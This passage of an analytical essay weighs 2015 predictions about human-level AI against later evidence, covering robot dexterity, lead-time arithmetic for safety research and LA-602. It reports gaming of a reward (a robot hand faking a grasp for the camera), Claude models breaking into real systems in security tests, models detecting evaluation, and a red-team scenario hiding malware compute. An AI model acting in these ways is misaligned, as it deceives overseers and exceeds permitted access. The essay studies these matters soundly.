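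Locating the baby was the weakest of Brooks's examples even in 2015. In late 2013, researchers at Berkeley had published a system that drew boxes around people and objects, so his complaint applied to captioning programs, not to computer vision in general. *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale* (Brooks, 2025) lists real-time detection of people and their poses among the tools that robots now have.

Brooks would not accept all of this as progress towards human-level AI. He wrote in the 2018 essay that when a program passes an eighth-grade science test, nobody should think it is "anywhere near human level". Such tests are meant for people, who can pass only if they understand the subject more generally, whereas a program can pass without that understanding. He cites a program by James Slagle that beat MIT students at freshman calculus in 1961 and was no use for anything else.

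This is a good objection to Slagle's program and to Aristo, but a weaker one to a model that passes the exam, writes the essay, translates it, answers questions about it and fixes a software bug. Brooks describes competence largely as the other things a person could do if they could do the first, so the more of them one system can do, the less his distinction explains. In 2018 he was also "supremely confident" that an AI program would need more than fifty years to meet the requirements for an MIT degree. Mathematics is unlikely to be the obstacle now.

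### Hands

Brooks's case is strongest on physical work. In the summer of 2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he reported that no robot had reliably demonstrated even one basic task of caring for the elderly, such as getting a person out of bed, washing them or helping them use the toilet. A baby is lighter but wriggles and can't follow instructions, so it would not obviously be easier to care for safely. Machines that bring a spoon to a disabled adult's mouth have been on sale since the early 2000s, but they depend on the adult to do the rest.

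His explanation is that dexterity depends on touch. In his essay on dexterity, he describes an experiment in which a woman took a match out of a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she needed about four times as long, although she could still see and had feeling in the rest of her hand. The human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors that respond to light pressure, roughly 1,000 of them in each fingertip. Companies such as Figure and Tesla were nevertheless training humanoid robots largely on video of people doing chores, which records none of what those people felt. People have spent more than a century learning to record and transmit sound and images, but there is no comparable technology for touch.

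Other roboticists disagree about how much this matters. Fernholz, in *He's the Godfather of Modern Robotics*, quotes Chris Paxton, a robotics researcher who rejected the essay's conclusion. The article also quotes Pras Velagapudi of Agility Robotics, who thinks general-purpose robots can be valuable without human-level dexterity. Researchers can also add touch sensors to robots. Brooks himself describes an MIT device that lets a person control a touch-sensitive robot hand with their fingers and records the data for training.

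The forecasts differ just as much. Scientific American contrasts Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said in March 2025 that the problem was "a few-years-away", with Brooks, who said the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity were more than ten years away. Both have a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells chips to robot makers and Brooks's company sells wheeled warehouse robots. So far the evidence supports Brooks. Fernholz reports that one company was offering a $20,000 household humanoid but planned to have employees operate it remotely for some of its work.

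Brooks's general rule is less convincing. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he says new research ideas take ten to twenty years to reach really solid laboratory demonstrations. ChatGPT appeared about five years after the research paper that introduced the transformer. Brooks could answer that neural networks are much older than the transformer, but research on robot hands is much older too.

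### What they said about AI in 2025 and 2026

Brooks has reviewed his own dated predictions every January since he made them in 2018. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026), he answers "No and yes" to whether he saw language models coming. He had predicted that the next big thing in AI would arrive between 2023 and 2027 and that someone had already published the key idea, but he didn't know what it would be. He judges his own predictions, and many are only that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year, which is easy to get right in a slow field. Still, many readers thought the predictions too pessimistic in 2018, and he now thinks he was too optimistic about household robots and deliveries to the door.

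He remains unimpressed by language models. He writes that they give "something that sounds like an answer", and recalls that ChatGPT once invented library functions for him and then apologised. He concedes "real progress" in coding assistants but calls the field narrow. That seems too grudging, since much of the world's business runs on software.

Self-driving taxis illustrate his distinction better. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars blocked intersections where the traffic lights had gone dark. The cars had instructions to treat such lights as four-way stops, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a remote human, and a backlog built up. By then, Waymo's cars drove well enough to carry paying passengers in five major cities, but they still needed people on call for situations that a human driver would have handled alone.

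Marcus faced a harder case in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. Armstrong and colleagues had used the same problem as an example of unpredictable insight. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026), Marcus called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it meant human-level AI had arrived. He wrote that Claude had needed months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician. It had also relied on Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and on a library of more than two million lines of mathematics written for Lean. Biology and business have nothing comparable. He likened the proof to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, a feat of brute force that did not carry over to much else.

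He is right about the guidance, although Alpöge also said, in a remark Mowshowitz quotes, that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His point about checking is the most important one, and METR's results on tasks that call for judgment support it. The comparison with Deep Blue is much weaker, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude is a general-purpose model that also writes software and essays. Marcus's complaint that the proof ran to 250,000 pages was soon out of date, because three days later a version of 76,000 lines appeared, down from 17 million.

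He has said consistently since 2016 that these systems are not reliable enough to trust. He was still saying so in November 2026, though he allowed that there was "an argument that things are improving". Unreliability is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to hand over a tax return, but this is a much smaller claim than the one in his Edge essay, where he was still waiting for a machine that could pass an eighth-grade exam.

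Brooks has gone the other way and, according to Fernholz, plans to write a book on why people won't create intelligence artificially for another 300 years. His evidence about hands might justify adding a decade or two to a forecast for household robots, but nothing in his scorecards comes close to supporting 300 years.

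## Tegmark and Tallinn on preparing before the date is known

Tegmark and Tallinn both want safety research to begin before anyone knows when human-level AI will arrive, and they don't answer long forecasts like Brooks's with shorter ones. They therefore have to show that the research can't wait and that researchers can do useful work before they know what they are making safe.

### The two essays

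Tegmark says that what we do about AI interests him more than what we think about it. People learned to make fire and then developed fire extinguishers and fire safety codes, and he holds that such precautions matter more as technology becomes more powerful. He then lists eight views that, in his opinion, nearly drown out the call for research:

1. Scaremongering. Journalists seem unable to write about AI without a picture of an armed robot.
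2. "It's impossible." A brain is quarks and electrons arranged as a computer, and no law of physics forbids a more intelligent arrangement.
3. "It won't happen in our lifetime." Nobody knows the probability, and he cites the odds from the Puerto Rico conference.
4. "Machines can't control humans." People control tigers by being smarter, not stronger.
5. "Machines don't have goals." Programmers already give goals to many AI systems.
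6. "AI isn't intrinsically malevolent." He agrees, but people who build a hydroelectric dam don't hate the ants whose hill they flood.
7. "Humans deserve to be replaced." Ask any parents how they would feel about a machine replacing their child.
8. "AI worriers don't understand how computers work." This is the charge the researchers laughed at.

Of the eight views, only the third is about dates. Tegmark most needed to answer the claim that safety research would be useless at this stage, but that claim is not among the eight. His own example lends it some support, because people had fire long before they had extinguishers. He also writes that attention to a technology's effects on society becomes timely "once success is in sight", and Brooks and Krauss denied that success was in sight.

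In his shorter essay, Tallinn writes that six months before the first nuclear test, Manhattan Project scientists prepared a report called LA-602 on whether a nuclear explosion could burn up the atmosphere. He calls it probably the first piece of research on existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. He wants at least as much care with AI, which he calls a "meta-technology" because it can develop further technologies, perhaps without human help. He regards clever arguments about consciousness and ethics as mostly a distraction, noting that nobody calls nuclear scientists' current work on containing fusion "nuclear ethics".

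### The shared argument

Neither man sets out his premises, but together they argue roughly as follows:

- Human-level AI may arrive within decades.
- If it goes wrong, the loss could be as great as the end of humanity.
- Making it safe is hard and may itself take decades.
- Researchers can do useful work on the problem now.

In a November 2014 blog post, Brooks had attacked the claim about dates. He cited Armstrong and Sotala's analysis of past predictions and concluded that "no one knows, they just guess". He told everybody to relax, since we would be "spectacularly lucky" to have AI with the intentionality of a lizard within thirty years. In January 2015, Rob Bensinger replied in MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* that if nobody can predict the date, nobody can be confident that it is distant. Someone in 1850 who knew about the many failed attempts at heavier-than-air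 flight could reasonably have doubted that it would come within 60 years, but could not justifiably have concluded that it was centuries away.

Bensinger admits that people in 2015 might equally be like someone in 1750 trying to anticipate the Wright brothers. His reply therefore shows that Brooks's confidence is unjustified, but not that an early date is likely. But Tegmark and Tallinn's argument for preparing only requires a more than negligible chance of an early date, and the expert surveys made that hard to deny.

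Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, challenges the claim about the stakes. People who consider existential risk overwhelmingly important often count the value of all future generations, and often also think that the risk is high. Thorstad argues that believing the risk is high tends to undermine the belief that it is overwhelmingly important. If the risk is the same in every century, then the higher it is, the sooner a later catastrophe will probably finish humanity, and the less there is to gain from surviving this one. In his simplest model, removing all the risk from the present century is worth only as much as one more century of human life, whether the risk was 1% or 20%. The result changes if the risk is high now but will later fall to almost nothing.

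Tegmark and Tallinn can accept all of this, because the deaths of everyone alive would be bad enough to justify a research programme costing a few million dollars. They can also largely accept the later view in Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* that researchers and policymakers should spend most of their time on more urgent AI risks, since such a small programme would take little of that time. In 2015 hardly anyone was working on long-term risks.

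Brooks made his best point about the difficulty of the problem in a 2017 essay on mistakes in predicting AI. Like Pinker, he expected engineers to add safeguards as they went, as they had with cars and aircraft, because people would first encounter machines that were somewhat less intelligent and less hostile. In an earlier reply to Brooks, Bensinger had quoted the computer scientist Kathleen Fisher, who said security usually lags behind because researchers take little interest in securing a capability until someone has shown that it works, and because security costs money and brings in no revenue. Bensinger added that it would be little comfort for human-level AI to be 200 years away if safe human-level AI were 250 years away.

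Adapting as we go works if the early failures are visible and survivable, and come long enough before the dangerous ones. Nobody in 2015 could show that they would meet these conditions, or how long the safety research would take. Bensinger made up his figures of 200 and 250 years to make a point, and Tegmark gave no basis for his 2017 estimate that it "might take decades to get the answers we need".

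### An illustration of lead time

A rough calculation, meant as an illustration and not a forecast, shows how the date of human-level AI and the length of safety research interact. The median answers of the most-cited AI authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey were a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2024 and a 50% chance by 2050. On a straight line between those points, the probability rises by about 1.5 percentage points a year. Safety research is assumed to take 20 years, and it is late if human-level AI arrives before it is finished.

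| Research starts | Length | Research ends | Chance of being late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 20 years | 2035 | 27% |
| 2030 | 20 years | 2050 | 50% |
| 2030 | 10 years | 2040 | 35% |
| 2030 | 5 years | 2035 | 27% |

Waiting fifteen years nearly doubles the chance of being late if the research takes as long whenever it starts. If researchers in 2030 know so much more that they can finish in five years, waiting doesn't raise that chance. The risk of waiting therefore depends largely on how much faster the work goes once people know what kind of machine they are dealing with.

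The problem remains even for someone who is fairly sure the date is far off. Suppose they put 90% probability on Krauss's date of 2135 and 10% on the survey's line. If the research takes 20 years, the chance that it finishes too late is 2.7% with a 2015 start and 5% with a 2030 start. That difference of 2.3 percentage points is enormous if everyone could die.

### Making an unknown design safe

The "too early" objection is strongest against the claim that useful work can start now. In March 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, compared working on evil AI to working on overpopulation on Mars. The comparison is glib, but the objection behind it is serious, because researchers who don't know how a machine will work may spend years making the wrong thing safe.

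In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord, who takes existential risk from AI very seriously, stated the objection more carefully than most skeptics did. He called it "nearsightedness". Early technical work may address the wrong risk, or the right risk in the wrong way. Mainstream researchers might have done the work anyway, or later tools might have made it easy. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done immediately would have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same work done later.

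Ord thought some kinds of work were worth more when done early: finding out which problems matter, acquiring skills, and recruiting others. He suggested that an hour spent on building a movement could produce a hundred hours of later work. He also mentioned "serial depth", meaning that some research has to go through stages that each depend on the last, so hiring twice as many people later doesn't halve the time. He was least certain of this factor, and examples from business suggested a lead of only a couple of years.

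On this view, Tegmark was right to want an early start but partly wrong about which work to begin. He called for "concrete research that needs to be done right now", whereas Ord's reasoning mostly supports Bostrom's other aim, having able people in place when the problem becomes clearer. Ord did allow that some early technical work would be worthwhile for its side effects, such as making the subject academically credible enough to attract more researchers.

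One can also reply directly to Ng that some questions arise for almost any capable system, whatever its design. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, which the Future of Life Institute wrote for potential grant applicants, includes questions about how to contain a system's software, detect an intent to deceive, and build a system that lets people correct it. The institute expected some of the survey's questions to prove less useful or timely than others.

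### LA-602 and the atmosphere

Tallinn got the date wrong. The first nuclear test took place in July 1945, and LA-602 dates from 1946. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, LA-602 summarised calculations physicists had already made. The physicist Edward Teller had raised the danger in 1942, and Hans Bethe soon judged it extremely unlikely. In a 1991 interview quoted by undefined314 on Physics Forums, Bethe recalled that Teller later gave the problem to Emil Konopinski, whose work put it "really at rest". The mistake doesn't destroy Tallinn's point, because scientists did consider the danger before they tested the bomb.

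LA-602 compares the rate at which reacting nitrogen nuclei release energy in very hot air with the rate at which the air loses energy as radiation. A reaction can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss. Where Konopinski, Teller and their co-author C. Marvin did not know a quantity, they deliberately assumed something dangerous. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. The smallest margin was a factor of about 1.6, at temperatures far beyond what the bombs then under consideration could produce. The three still called further work highly desirable, because the argument was complex and had too little experimental support.

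Nobody can do the same for AI. Researchers know of no quantity that, like energy, has to balance before a system becomes dangerous, and they have no agreed worst case to use in place of what they don't know. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues, including Tegmark, took a step towards such numbers by having AI models play games in which weaker models tried to keep stronger ones in check.

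The nearest counterpart so far is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), but it builds its case from a chain of judgments, which is much looser reasoning than an energy balance. The company considers it "unlikely" that its models have strong covert capabilities, and "very unlikely" that they have a severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. (Misalignment here means that a model pursues something its developers did not intend.) One limitation the company lists is that the models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

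The analogy also supports less than Tallinn wanted it to. The physicists could do their calculation because they knew the relevant nuclear physics and roughly how much energy a bomb would release. Likewise, Anthropic could only assess models that it had already trained. LA-602 is a good precedent for checking a dangerous machine before switching it on, but someone can consistently accept it and still think that safety work should wait until the builders know what they are building.

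### What the early research produced

In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute announced grants of about $7 million to 37 research teams, mostly from a donation by Musk. The recipients included Russell, Bostrom, MIRI and AI Impacts. In 2016 Russell and colleagues at Berkeley published a simple model of a robot with an off switch. If the robot is unsure what a person wants, it can have a reason to let that person turn it off, because the person's decision is evidence that its plan was bad. This answers Omohundro's argument in principle, but developers would have to give a system the right kind of uncertainty about human wishes and preserve it, and nobody knows how to guarantee that in a large language model.

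The best evidence that early work can be useful is a paper on learning from human preferences, which researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Legg, posted on 12 June 2017. They tested their method on video games and simulated robots. In one test, people watched pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and chose the better one, and the program inferred from their choices what to aim for. It learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. Researchers at Google posted their paper on the transformer the same day. Five years later, OpenAI used the preference method to train ChatGPT, which is a transformer. So it is possible to develop a safety technique before knowing the design of the system that will need it.

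The technique's inventors noticed at once that it is not a full solution. People reward what looks right to them, so in one experiment a robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to place itself between the ball and the camera, where it only appeared to be grasping it. The technique also made language models much more useful as products, which may have brought advanced AI closer.

Other early work bears out Ord's warning. MIRI spent years on the mathematical foundations of idealised reasoning agents, and little of this has helped anyone control language models. In late 2020 it announced that its main research effort, begun in 2017, had largely failed. Progress on supervising systems that outperform their supervisors has been slow too. Researchers described this problem, "scalable oversight", in 2016. Ten years later, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated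 AI Research* (2026), nobody had documented a leading AI company using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR assessed Anthropic's argument that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they tentatively agreed, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed the review's publication. Still, METR had also relied on the models' limited capabilities a year earlier, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage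 Risk Report* (2025).

This reassurance weakens as models become more capable, and Kinniment and colleagues warn that capabilities are becoming harder to measure. Anthropic itself raised its rating for this risk from "very low" to "low", as the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out. Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests, which Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames partly on the company's own operational security and partly on alignment problems. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

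Eleven years after the Edge essays, the people checking the most advanced models could not base their reassurance on safety research. Tegmark and Tallinn were right that the problem was hard. It is less clear that a bigger effort in 2015 would have made much difference, because researchers could hardly have used the systems of the time to study many of the current difficulties, such as models that detect when someone is testing them.

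### Later positions

In early 2017 Krauss and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft ran a workshop on AI risks at Arizona State University, "Envisioning and Addressing Adverse AI Outcomes", with money from Musk and Tallinn. According to a Bloomberg report on TechCentral, about 40 scientists, security experts and policy specialists split into attackers and defenders and worked through scenarios that had to be realistic and 5 to 25 years away. In a session on AI-enabled malware, the defenders argued that the attack would need so much computing power that someone would notice. The attackers replied that they could hide it, for instance by getting innocent people to play an addictive video game.

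Krauss said planning had begun about two years earlier, around the time of his Edge essay. He evidently did not think that all work on AI risks should wait. But he did not need to revise his 120-year figure, since stock-market manipulation and automated hacking don't require human-level AI. He said afterwards that some things people think of as cataclysmic "may turn out to be just fine".

Marcus went further in March 2023, when he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute calling for a pause in training the largest models. In May he told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should review AI systems for safety before companies release them widely, much as it does with drugs, and he called for an international agency. He worried about misinformation, unreliable systems and unaccountable companies. These concerns did not depend on when human-level AI would arrive, and he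 had not concluded that it was near.

Several others also shifted their positions. Hassabis, Legg, Suleyman and Norvig signed a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, though the three DeepMind founders kept building AI. Dennett, who had called such alarms a distraction, wrote in *The Atlantic* that year that AI programs posing as people were the most dangerous artifacts in human history. He was worried about damage to trust and freedom, not a machine takeover. Pinker, by contrast, repeated his case against the fears in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*.

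In 2015 Tegmark and Tallinn wanted safety research to proceed alongside AI development. In 2023 they went further and signed the letter calling on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, which none of the leading laboratories did. A few weeks after the letter, in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, Tegmark (2023) compared the response to superintelligence to humanity ignoring an approaching asteroid. In October 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be safe.

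This follows from their original argument about lead time. If the research is behind schedule and more money won't speed it up enough, the only option left is to delay the machines. But a halt is much harder to ask for than a research programme. Skeptics about the date could sign the 2015 letter without giving anything up, while a halt would require companies to abandon the product they are racing to build. Tallinn has a stake in one of those companies, Anthropic, whose first large funding round he led in 2021.
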